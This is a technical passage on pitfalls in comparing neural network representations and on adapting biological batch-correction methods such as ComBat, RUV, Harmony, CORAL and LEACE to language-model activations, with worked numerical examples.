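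Such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it. Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce CKA heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree or a goblin, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%. A low CKA can therefore result from a group offset that doesn't affect the output.

### A few dominant inputs

One very long activation can have the same effect. Suppose one model's activations for 1,000 inputs are equally long and scattered evenly over 100 dimensions. If a second model gives the same activations but makes one of them 30 times longer, CKA between the two models is only about 0.13, because products involving the long activation dominate the second model's table.

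Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied large image networks whose CKA heatmaps show a block of many consecutive layers with similar representations. In these layers, a small set of images had much longer activations than the rest, and the long activations pointed in similar directions. Removing the 10% of images that contributed most to the first principal component eliminated the block in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough.

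The images with the longest activations, which dominated the CKA scores, had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another. Two networks with the same design could therefore have very similar CKA heatmaps and still score low when compared with each other. The difference is real, since solid blue images strongly activated the first network and solid white ones the second. But it concerns a simple property of a few images, and the researchers could remove the block from the heatmap by changing the training method without making the network generalize worse. A researcher should at least recompute CKA without the longest activations before concluding that two models represent most inputs differently.

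### Similarity without a relationship

CKA can also be too high. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for its value when both sets of activations are unrelated random numbers. If both have P dimensions and there are N inputs, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

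With 768 dimensions, unrelated activations would score about 0.88 on 100 inputs, 0.43 on 1,000 and 0.07 on 10,000. This is mainly because the diagonal of each table contains every input's dot product with itself, which is large in both models whether or not they have anything in common. Real activations vary less evenly than random numbers, so the bias is usually smaller.

A debiased version of CKA corrects for this. Murphy and colleagues used both versions to compare image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For one type of recording, magnetoencephalography, shuffling the pictures didn't lower ordinary CKA, and debiased CKA was zero with or without shuffling. Debiasing doesn't solve the problem of dominant inputs, which Nguyen and colleagues found while using an unbiased estimator.

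Two models can also look similar because they received the same inputs. Pictures with similar pixels tend to have similar first-layer activations in almost any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding different noise to every weight of a trained image network. The first-layer CKA similarity between the random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a finetuned version of it.

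Their correction makes a third table, of similarities between the raw inputs, and uses regression to subtract as much of it as possible from each model's table. This lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. The demonstration used only 20 images, so small-sample bias probably inflated the scores too. In a larger test, the researchers compared 50 pairs of trained networks with pairs of random ones. At the fourth of eight blocks, the corrected measure distinguished all 50 trained pairs from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished none or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. In the deeper blocks, both measures failed almost completely.

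### Are models converging?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence was that similarity scores rose with model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the scores would rise even without convergence. Larger models have more dimensions, which inflates measures such as CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a larger model has more chances of a high score.

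Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems with a permutation test.

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle which image goes with which caption, using the same shuffle for all layers, and find the maximum again. Repeat this many times.
3. Take the value t that only 5% of the results exceed.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

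*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing shared neighbours with CKA changes two things at once, because shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a third measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points, and counts the links that two models' trees share. This count also rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with the neighbour measure was 0.968.

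At least half of the links in a minimum spanning tree join a point to its nearest neighbour, because the tree always includes such a link for every point. The high correlation may therefore come largely from these local links.

You et al. also gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between models. Under a rule that cut the weight by about two thirds for a 10% difference in length, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. The scores also increased less with model size, which is more informative because any such rule lowers the scores themselves. This supports both papers' conclusion that models share neighbours more than distances.

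The shuffled null rules out similarity that would arise without any link between images and captions, but the link could still be a simple one. If both models only separated maps from photographs, they would share more neighbours than chance. To test for finer similarity, a researcher would have to shuffle captions only within each kind of image.

### The gap between images and text in CLIP

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of length 1 in the same space, and training raises the cosine similarity of matching images and captions above that of mismatched ones. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that images and captions still occupy completely separate regions of this space, so a picture of a dog does not end up next to the words "a dog". On 5,000 matching pairs, the mean image vector and the mean text vector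 were 0.82 apart.

The gap between two encoders' outputs exists before training, even if the encoders have the same design and process the same inputs. Liang and colleagues found that the outputs of a network with random weights point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 for one image network. When they initialized a network 25 times with different random weights and gave every version the same data, each version's outputs formed a separate narrow cone.

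The training loss provides little pressure to close the gap.

1. For an image x, the loss gives each caption y in the batch a score of x·y/τ and converts the scores into probabilities. The constant τ, called the temperature, is 0.01 in the finished model.
2. Adding a vector c to every caption adds x·c/τ to all the scores for that image. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same.
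3. The loss also works in reverse, scoring every image for a given caption. Adding c to the captions now changes each image's score by x·c/τ. This has no effect if x·c is the same for all images, which means that the images do not vary along c.

Apart from the effect of rescaling vectors to length 1, a gap between image and text embeddings doesn't change the loss if it is at right angles to the variation among images. Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, proved that under certain conditions, minimizing the loss produces a gap at right angles to the embeddings. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's vectors by hand, measured the loss, and concluded that training actively keeps images and text at a distance that depends on the temperature.

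Initialization is probably not the whole explanation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an experiment in which a gap still appeared by the end of training, even without differences in modality or initialization. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched training pairs, too little training, and an imbalance in how much information images and captions contain.

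### Does closing the gap help?

CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class name whose vector has the highest dot product with the image's vector. Adding the same vector c to every class name's vector doesn't change the choice, because it raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Adding c to the image's vector adds c·y to the score of each class, where y is the class name's vector, so the choice can change if c·y differs between classes. Suppose an image scores 0.25 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog". If c·y is 0.02 higher for "dog" than for "cat", the choice changes to "dog".

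The angle between the modality gap and the differences between classes may explain much of the disagreement in the literature over how changing the gap affects accuracy. Shifting one modality along the gap should be harmless if the two are nearly perpendicular and harmful otherwise. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap improved accuracy on several tasks. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that steadily shrinking it with a linear correction eventually reduced accuracy across ten image datasets, while learned corrections maintained or improved accuracy. Chowers and colleagues found that for many models, moving one modality towards the mean of the other did not reduce accuracy and made the answers more robust to small disturbances of the vectors.

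Studies that retrain the model are harder to interpret. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes work in which adding terms to the loss reduced the modality gap and improved classification. Those terms also spread the vectors more evenly, so the improvement may have had little to do with the gap. A learned correction does not always close the gap either. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a learned linear map of the text vectors narrowed the gap on three datasets and slightly widened it on a fourth.

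For ordinary classification, the size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how well CLIP has matched images with text. The gap matters more in a search over a mixed collection, where an irrelevant caption could rank above a relevant picture for a text query simply because the caption is also text. CKA between the two encoders would not detect the gap, because it centers each set of vectors.

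### Comparing models with a seed baseline

Even a measure with suitable invariances will show some difference between any two training runs. To attribute a difference to the training data, a researcher has to show that it is larger than the difference between runs that vary only in their random seed. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses this comparison to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English.

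The researchers trained 40 small language models with the same design and 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and others also learned one of eight other languages. The researchers chose 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, and measured where 1,000 English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell along each one. They defined the disagreement between two models as the average absolute difference in these positions. They then subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different random seeds, which was 2.26 after 1,500 training steps and 3.20 after 3,000.

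| What the models share | English-only model | Bilingual model | Median excess, same English documents | Median excess, different English documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 | 0.32 |

In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than the average difference between seeds, but only by 7–17%. That average comes from just three pairs of seeds, and at 1,500 steps the standard deviation across those pairs was 0.18, about as large as the excess. If the three pairs happened to be unusually similar, the average would be too low and all 32 excesses would be too large, so the 32 positive results are much weaker evidence than 32 independent ones. Each bilingual condition also had only one seed.

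Each way of matching the models leaves a different alternative explanation. When the amount of English is equal, the bilingual model has trained for twice as long, and disagreement grows with training in the English-only results. When total training is equal, the bilingual model has seen half as much English. A model trained on the same English plus 1,500 steps of other material, such as computer code, would help separate the effect of a second language from both alternatives.

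### What the alignment maps can rule out

Mukherjee and colleagues aligned each pair of models before comparing them. They used 3,000 common words, excluding the test concepts, to find the rotation that brought one model's vectors closest to the other's. The excess averaged 0.386 across the sixteen comparisons with shared documents, whether they fitted the rotation to input embeddings or to internal activations.

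This agreement is not evidence of robustness, because the rotation cannot affect the result. A concept's position is the dot product of its vector with the contrast direction in the same model. Rotating the model turns both vectors together, so their dot product is the same with or without alignment.

The disagreement measure is sensitive to translation. If one model adds a constant vector to all its activations, every concept moves by the same amount along a given contrast, and the disagreement can rise even though the concepts keep their relative positions. An affine map, which can stretch, rotate and shift the vectors, could remove this offset. The excess disagreement was 0.580 with an affine map, but the researchers report fitting that map to the input embeddings, so its shift may not match the offset in the internal activations. Subtracting each model's mean activation before measuring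 the positions would be a simple way to test how much of the excess comes from a constant offset.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 100 ordinary physical words, such as body parts, as a control. These showed an excess of 0.483, larger than the 0.386 for the main concepts, many of which concern culture, religion and social values. The researchers therefore describe the effect as a general change in representation, not a specifically cultural one. A constant offset would also affect both sets of words.

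## How batch-correction methods work on activations

Subtracting each model's mean would remove a constant offset between two models, but models can also differ in scale, in correlations, or by an amount that depends on the input. Biologists have correction methods for all of these differences, and each method assumes something about how the batch changed the measurements. To apply one to a network, a researcher makes a table with one row per activation vector and one column per coordinate, instead of one row per sample and one column per gene. The same calculations can be run on this table even if the method's assumption doesn't make sense for activations.

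### One shift for each group

Group centering moves every group as a rigid block. If m_g is the mean of group g and m is the overall mean, an activation x becomes

x′ = x − m_g + m.

Shifting each group of activations so that its mean matches the overall mean leaves distances within the group unchanged. *LEACE* proves that when the researcher knows the group of every activation, this shift makes the group means equal with the smallest possible mean squared change, however one weights the directions. Its weakness is that it assumes the average content is the same in every group.

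Linear regression can relax that assumption. In *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies*, Ritchie, Phipson and colleagues (2015) describe the limma package, which fits a separate linear model to each gene and can include the batch alongside the biological conditions. Its function *removeBatchEffect* fits both together and subtracts only the batch part. For activations, the model for each coordinate is

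coordinate = baseline + content effects + group offset + remainder.

In the earlier example of 100 prompts, 45 of the 50 tests and 5 of the 50 other prompts were multiple choice. Being a test added 3 to a coordinate, and being multiple choice added 7. If we ignore noise, the two corrections give different answers.

1. Multiple-choice prompts average 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 9.4 more than the rest, because more of them are tests.
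2. Centering each format removes the whole 9.4. Tests and other prompts start 8.6 apart and end up 8.6 − 0.8 × 9.4 = 1.08 apart.
3. Regression on both labels attributes only 7 to the format. After subtracting it, tests and other prompts are 8.6 − 0.8 × 7 = 3 apart, which is correct.

By default, *removeBatchEffect* centers the groups without any content terms, so the user has to list the content differences to protect. It also accepts a second grouping and continuous nuisance variables, such as prompt length. Regression still assumes that the format adds the same vector to tests as to other prompts, and it can't protect content that nobody has labelled.

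### Offsets and scales in ComBat

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 for studies with small batches. According to their abstract, reproduced in Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, existing methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch. ComBat works in four steps.

1. For each gene, estimate the overall level and the effects of known conditions. Subtract them and divide by the gene's standard deviation.
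2. In each batch, calculate the mean γ̂ and the variance δ̂² of each gene's standardized values.
3. Pull these estimates towards values typical of the other genes in the same batch. *Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays with modified ComBat* gives the assumed distributions, which are normal for the offsets and inverse gamma for the variances.
4. Subtract the adjusted offset, divide by the adjusted scale, and undo step 1.

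Step 3 is an example of empirical Bayes estimation, in which the data themselves supply the prior. For the offset, it gives

γ* = wγ̂ + (1 − w)γ̄, with w = nτ² / (nτ² + δ²),

where n is the number of samples in the batch, γ̄ is the average offset across genes, and τ² is the variance of the offsets across genes. Suppose τ is 0.25 and δ is 1. With 10 samples, w is 0.38, so most of the estimate comes from the other genes. With 5,000 activations, w is 0.997 and the pooling makes almost no difference.

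This calculation treats the activations as independent, but activations from the same passage are not. Suppose the 5,000 tokens come from 10 passages and any two tokens in a passage have a correlation of 0.1. Their mean is about as precise as the mean of 98 independent tokens, so w should be 0.86. ComBat would still use 0.997 because it counts each row as an independent sample. Adding passages would make the mean much more precise than adding tokens from the same passages.

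Pooling is also harder to justify for a network than for gene data, where a brighter scan could raise the readings of many genes at once. In the residual stream, flipping the sign of a coordinate and of every weight connected to it doesn't change the network's behaviour, so the average offset across coordinates has little meaning.

Without pooling or content terms, ComBat amounts to standardizing each coordinate within each group and then restoring a common mean and scale:

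x′ⱼ = mⱼ + (sⱼ / s_gj)(xⱼ − m_gj),

where j is the coordinate, s_gj is its standard deviation in group g, and sⱼ is the common standard deviation. Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *scBatchProx*, use a formula of this form to correct embeddings of cells, with the option of setting the ratio of standard deviations to 1. They treat the result as a target and penalize large changes, so their method goes only part of the way.

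Zhang and colleagues offer two variants of ComBat. One adjusts only the means, for cases where the batches don't differ in spread or the difference is real. The other leaves one reference batch untouched and adjusts the others to match it. They designed the reference version for medical tests that researchers develop on one dataset and apply to later ones. Probes are used the same way. If a probe's training data serve as the reference, the researcher can correct new groups one at a time without refitting the probe. With ordinary ComBat, adding a group can change the corrected values of all the others.

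### Why scaling depends on the axes

Rotating the activations does not affect group centering. If R is a rotation, then

R(x − m_g + m) = Rx − Rm_g + Rm,

so centering before the rotation gives the same result as centering after it. Scaling each coordinate separately lacks this property, as an example with two groups in two dimensions shows. Both groups have a mean of zero.

| | Group A | Group B |
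|---|---|---|
| Variances along the original axes | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 1.8 |
| Correlation between the original coordinates | 0 | 0 |
| Variances after rotating the axes by 45° | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Correlation after the rotation | 0.8 | −0.8 |

On the original axes, standardizing each coordinate by group leaves both groups with variances of 1 and no correlation, so their spreads no longer differ. On the rotated axes, every variance is already 1, so the same procedure changes nothing. The axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so the result of standardizing its coordinates is largely arbitrary too.

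Scaling can still help with the few coordinates that have extreme values, as Timkey and van Schijndel found. Coordinates make more sense as units inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately. For the residual stream, dividing each centered group by a single number, such as its root-mean-square length, is safer because rotation doesn't change lengths. This would equalize the overall spread but leave the two groups in the table as different as before.

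### Estimating unwanted factors

All these methods need a group label. *Removing unwanted variation* (RUV) methods can work without one. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor*, write the model as

Y = Xβ + Wα + ε,

where Y is the data table, X holds the factors of interest for each sample, W holds the unwanted factors, β and α are their effects on each gene, and ε is noise. For prompts, one column of W might be how exam-like each layout is, and the matching row of α would be the direction in which layout moves the activations.

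RUV estimates the unwanted part from measurements in which the property of interest cannot vary. Negative control genes do not respond to that property, so any strong pattern they share across samples should be unwanted. Control samples can also be used. If a laboratory measures the same tissue in two settings and subtracts one result from the other, the tissue's signal cancels, leaving only unwanted effects and noise. A singular value decomposition of many such differences then finds the main directions in α.

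Jacob and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 100 samples and 10,000 genes. Another 10 samples had two replicates each, with the same factors of interest but different unwanted ones. The table gives the squared error in the corrected data divided by the squared size of the clean data.

| Method | Independent factors | Partly confounded | Completely confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
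| No correction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ComBat | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Control genes, full removal | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Control genes, partial removal | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Replicates | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Partial removal uses ridge regression, which penalizes large values of α and so leaves some unwanted variation in place. It does slightly worse when the factors are independent and much better when they are confounded. Replicates work equally well in all three cases because they provide samples of the same tissue under different conditions, which the confounded samples lack. The simulation favours every method, though, because the data follow the assumed model and each method received the true values of its settings.

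Control genes have no obvious counterpart in the residual stream. A coordinate that doesn't respond to the property would start to respond after a rotation, so there is little reason to expect such coordinates. But the replicate method did slightly better (0.28 in all three cases) when Jacob and colleagues gave it only the genes that were not valid controls. With activations, a researcher could use replicates to find the unwanted directions and remove each activation's component along them.

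This works well in the simulation partly because α and β are random vectors with 10,000 entries, so they are almost at right angles to each other. In a network, the direction for exam layout may overlap with the direction for being a test, in which case deleting one would delete part of the other.

Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) needs neither controls nor batch labels. According to *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect*, it subtracts the effects of the known factors, applies a singular value decomposition to the residuals, and treats the strongest patterns as hidden factors. The paper warns that these may include unknown but important biological differences. The equivalent risk is greater for a network, because its activations are recorded with almost no measurement error. If a researcher has labelled only whether each statement is true, the strongest remaining patterns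 are likely to reflect topic, position or language, all of which the network may use.

### Neutral prompts as negative controls

Some laboratories include the same reference material in every batch. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* describes a correction that works on logarithms of the readings. In each batch, it subtracts the average of three replicates of the reference sample from every other sample, so the samples under study don't affect the estimated offset.

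A similar correction is possible for language models, and the following design is a proposal. The researcher chooses a set of neutral prompts in which the property of interest is absent or constant, then runs every one of them under every condition, such as each prompt template. If c_g is the mean activation of the neutral prompts under condition g and c is their mean over all conditions, the correction is

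x′ = x − c_g + c.

Suppose every test is multiple choice and no other prompt is. The averages of the two groups differ by 10 in some coordinate, with 7 due to the format and 3 due to being a test. If the same neutral prompts average 7 higher in multiple-choice format than in free form, the correction leaves the true difference of 3, while group centering would leave 0.

The calculation assumes that the format affects neutral prompts in the same way as the others, and that neutral prompts stay neutral in every format. The second assumption is doubtful for evaluation awareness, because an exam layout may make any question look like a test. The measured 7 would then include part of the property itself. The second assumption is more plausible for a property such as truth, since putting a statement into an exam template does not make it false.

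With many conditions, a researcher could adapt CellANOVA, a method for single-cell data that Sankaran (2025) explains in *Managing Batch Effects in Biological Data*. It assumes that a pool of control samples, for example from healthy people, has the same underlying biology in every batch. A singular value decomposition of the differences among the controls gives a small set of batch directions, and the method removes only the part of each sample's offset along those directions. With neutral prompts as the controls, it would keep any offset in directions along which those prompts did not differ.

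The number of directions is a matter of judgement. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* recommends trying a range of values and judging the results by several metrics and prior biological knowledge. For activations, one useful check would be to estimate the directions from half of the neutral prompts and see whether the correction aligns the other half. Another would be to include a known difference, such as language, and check that it survives the correction.

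Neutral prompts can also measure an offset between two models. Minder and colleagues did essentially this when they compared finetuned and original models on unrelated text, although for them the offset was the main finding.

### Corrections that vary within a group

Group centering can misalign groups that contain different mixtures of content. Suppose chemistry questions and poems form two clusters 10 apart. One prompt source is 80% chemistry and the other is 80% poems, so their means differ by 6 even if the sources have no offset at all. Centering each source would move the chemistry questions from one source 6 away from those in the other. *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis of single-cell transcriptomic datasets* likewise criticizes linear corrections for assuming the same mixture of cell types in every batch.

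Mutual nearest neighbours (MNN) correction is designed to compare similar data points across batches. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* describes the steps.

1. Scale each cell's measurements to length 1.
2. Find pairs of cells from different batches that are each among the other's nearest neighbours.
3. Calculate the difference between the two cells in each pair.
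4. Use these differences to correct all the cells in the batch, including those without a partner.

The method requires the batches to share at least one cell type, and it assumes that the batch effect is smaller than the biological variation and orthogonal to it. If the offset c between two batches is orthogonal to every difference x − y between the contents of their cells, the squared distance between two cells in different batches is ‖x − y‖² + ‖c‖². The offset adds the same amount to every squared cross-batch distance, so each cell keeps the same nearest neighbours in the other batch. With activations, an offset that lies partly along the content differences could cause the method to pair chemistry questions with poems.

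Researchers often already know which neural network activations to pair, such as those from the same request in two templates or the same token in two models with shared coordinates, so they don't need to search for neighbours. They can estimate the offset from the differences within these pairs, even when it is large or overlaps with the content.

Harmony, another method for single-cell data, also lets the correction vary with content. *CellPainTR* (Caruzzo and Ye, 2025) summarizes it as repeated clustering and linear adjustment. Harmony usually starts from principal components and works as follows.

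1. Give each point a set of weights that describe how strongly it belongs to each cluster, while favouring clusters that contain a mixture of batches.
2. Within each cluster, estimate how far each batch lies from the cluster's centre.
3. Move each point by the weighted average of these displacements for its batch.
4. Repeat until the clusters settle.

If r_k is a point's weight for cluster k and d_kg is the displacement of group g in that cluster, the correction is

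x′ = x − Σ r_k d_kg.

For example, a template might shift chemistry questions by (2, 0) and poems by (0, 2). A question that belongs half to each cluster would move back by (1, 1). No single offset could correct both kinds of prompt. Cluster-Norm also centers within clusters, but it clusters only once and doesn't favor clusters that mix templates.

That preference rests on the assumption that the groups should overlap, which is reasonable for two templates applied to the same requests but not for attention and MLP outputs. Caruzzo and Ye also point out that Harmony has to reprocess the whole dataset when new data arrive, which makes it awkward to use with a probe that has to work on new prompts.

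### Matching covariances

Correlation alignment (CORAL) changes a group's spread in all directions at once. If X holds the activations of one group as rows, C_s is their covariance matrix and C_t is the covariance matrix of a reference group, the corrected activations are

X′ = X C_s^(−1/2) C_t^(1/2).

CORAL's first matrix whitens the group's activations, and its second gives them the reference group's variances and correlations. Unlike coordinate-wise scaling, CORAL doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the data rotates both matrices too.

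Li, Kirchoff and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based Morphology Profiles*, used CORAL with negative controls to correct batch effects in the output activations of an image network. The network turned microscope images of drug-treated cells into vectors of 128 numbers. Without correction, the vectors mainly reflected which source had supplied the images. The researchers estimated both covariance matrices only from the negative controls, which were wells that had received the solvent DMSO and no test compound, then applied the correction to all wells. If they had used all the wells for the estimates, a laboratory that happened to test stronger drugs would have had a larger covariance, and the correction would have shrunk the drugs' real effects.

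The formula doesn't include the means, so if two groups have the same covariance, it leaves them unchanged however far apart their means are. To remove an offset as well, a researcher has to subtract means separately, preferably the means of the controls.

Covariance matrices are also hard to estimate for large models. A matrix has 8,256 distinct entries for 128 dimensions and about 8.4 million for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA2-7B. Like any whitening, C_s^(−1/2) scales up directions with little variance, which would be a problem for attention outputs.

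Matching covariances exactly does not guarantee that directions keep their meaning, because any rotation applied between whitening and the second matrix still gives the covariance C_t. CORAL applies no rotation, which is reasonable when the groups share a coordinate system. For two separately trained models, the rotation has to come from matched inputs, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison.

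### Erasing the group label

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes all linear information about a label, and it doesn't need to know the label of a new activation. It uses the formula

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − m),

where W is the matrix that whitens the data, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P projects onto the directions in which the whitened group means differ. In other words, LEACE whitens the data, finds the component that carries the label, converts that component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

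LEACE applies the same transformation to every activation, whatever its group, so it also removes variation within groups. In the 1,000-dimension example, the groups' means were 8 apart. Centering moves every activation by 4, a squared change of 16. LEACE deletes the whole coordinate along the line between the means, an average squared change of 17. The extra 1 is the variance within groups along that line. With k groups, LEACE deletes at most k − 1 directions.

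Whitening keeps this damage small by taking correlations into account. *LEACE* gives an example with two independent variables, a and z, that are each 1 or −1 at random. The label is z, and the activation is (a, a + z). Setting the second coordinate to zero erases the label, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with a, the value of the first coordinate. This also erases the label, but the squared change is only 1.

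This matters when researchers erase a label inside a running model to measure how much the model depends on it. *LEACE* describes erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. Each layer's correction had to be fitted after the earlier layers' corrections were in place, because every change alters the activations in later layers. In LLaMA-7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations raised it to 3.24. Both methods remove the same linear information, so much of the older method's damage must come from disturbing other features.

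LEACE can also make activations longer, because it may replace a deleted component with a larger one predicted from the rest. At some layers, the activations grew until the model produced invalid numbers. Mixing in just enough orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from increasing fixed this problem.

Like group centering, LEACE uses only the group label, so it has the same problem when that label is associated with content. Let e be the difference in mean activation between tests and other prompts in the same format, and let f be the difference in mean activation between the two formats for prompts of the same kind. In the 100-prompt example, the overall mean difference between formats is f + 0.8e.

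1. LEACE maps f + 0.8e to zero. If e becomes e′, then f must become −0.8e′, so the format can still be read among tests alone, with the difference pointing the opposite way along e′.
2. He and colleagues propose a version called TC-LEACE, which equalizes the means within each kind of prompt. It maps f to zero, so the overall difference between formats becomes 0.8e′.
3. Both differences can be zero only if e′ is zero, which means that the linear difference between tests and other prompts has disappeared too.

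He et al. proved that this conflict arises for any two associated yes-or-no labels. They also compared LEACE and TC-LEACE on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while erasing whether a chest tube was present. TC-LEACE recovered most of the task performance that LEACE had lost. Among images with the same diagnosis, the amount of information about the tube stayed within a preset margin of its level under LEACE.

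After TC-LEACE, a probe may still detect the format well. Anyone who knows which of the 100 prompts are tests can guess the format with an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.8/2 = 0.9. A researcher who wants to keep the difference between tests and other prompts would therefore be wrong to aim for a format-probe AUROC of 0.5.

### Correcting the data or modelling the group

The methods differ in what a researcher has to know, and in whether the corrected activations depend on the choice of axes.

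| Method | Information required | Depends on the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Group centering | Group of every activation | No |
| Regression with content terms | Group and content of every activation | No |
| ComBat | Group, and any content to protect | Yes |
| RUV with replicates | The same inputs under different conditions | No |
| SVA | Content to protect | No |
| MNN and Harmony | Group of every activation | No, if all coordinates are kept |
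| CORAL | Group, and a reference group | No |
| LEACE | Group labels for fitting only | No |

A researcher can also leave the data uncorrected and include the group in the analysis. According to Sankaran, corrected data are easy to reuse but may contain artifacts of the correction, whereas a model that accounts for batches has to be built for each new question.

When the final analysis is a regression, the developers of limma recommend including the batch in the model instead of correcting the data first. Gordon Smyth, one of the developers, gave this advice in the support-forum thread *Removing batch effect from gene expression before Limma linear modelling*. In the 100-prompt example, both approaches estimate the difference between tests and other prompts as 3. But a standard test on the corrected data would treat the format effect as known exactly and ignore the overlap between format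 and purpose, so its confidence interval would be only about 60% as wide as it should be.

For a probe, modelling the group can be as simple as giving each group its own constant:

score = w·x + a_g.

The constant a_g absorbs the group offset, so the weights w have to predict the property from differences within groups. A probe on centered activations is a special case, because w·(x − m_g) + b equals w·x + (b − w·m_g). With least squares, both probes give the same weights. The free constant can also capture how common the property is in each group, so the probe's accuracy should be compared with that of guessing from the group alone.

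An even simpler option is to measure the probe's AUROC separately in each group. The offset adds the same constant to every score in a group, so it doesn't change their order or the AUROC. Sankaran similarly suggests running the whole analysis in each batch and checking that the findings agree. Each group must contain examples with both values of the property, so this approach doesn't work when the property is completely confounded with the group.

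Plots and nearest-neighbour searches can't include a group term, so the data must be corrected first. The *removeBatchEffect* documentation recommends the function for such uses, including PCA and heatmaps. A researcher can plot the corrected activations and test the claim on the original ones, with group as a term in the statistical model.

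## When correction removes real structure or creates false structure

Correcting data can shrink a real difference between groups or create a false one. Both errors are most likely when the property under study is distributed differently across the groups. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where researchers have used these methods longest, but some recent tests used the outputs of neural networks.

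### Centering data that have no batch effect

Suppose batch 1 contains nine samples of type A and one of type B, and batch 2 contains one of type A and nine of type B. In some coordinate, type A averages 2 and type B averages 0 in both batches, so there is no batch effect. The batch means still differ, at 1.8 and 0.2, because batch 1 contains more of type A. Centering each batch subtracts these means.

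| Samples | Number | Average before | Average after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in batch 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B in batch 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.8 |
| A in batch 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B in batch 2 | 9 | 0 | −0.2 |

The A samples now average 0.36 and the B samples −0.36, so the difference between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.72. With two batches and two types, centering leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the difference, where r is the correlation between the batch and type labels. Here r is 0.8, so the fraction is 0.36. Collecting a thousand times as many samples in the same proportions would not change this fraction. If each batch had five samples of each type, r would be 0 and centering would leave the full difference.

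Regression on both labels recovers the full difference, as it did for the 100 prompts, because A exceeds B by 2 within each batch.

With three types, centering can also create a difference. Suppose A and B both average 2 and C averages 0. If batch 1 is half A and half C, and batch 2 is all B, the batch means are 1 and 2. After centering, A averages 1 and B averages 0.

### Why a protected difference looks too certain

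A researcher might therefore protect the difference between A and B by subtracting only the estimated batch effect, then test the result as if it were clean data. As with the 100 prompts, the estimate is correct but the test understates its uncertainty. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) derived the size of this error in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*.

1. With n_A and n_B samples in a batch, the estimated difference has a variance of σ²/ν, where σ² is the variance of the noise and ν = 1/(1/n_A + 1/n_B). For nine and one, ν is 0.9.
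2. The two batches together give a ν of 1.8.
3. A test that ignores the batches counts ten samples of each type, so it uses 1/(1/10 + 1/10) = 5 instead.
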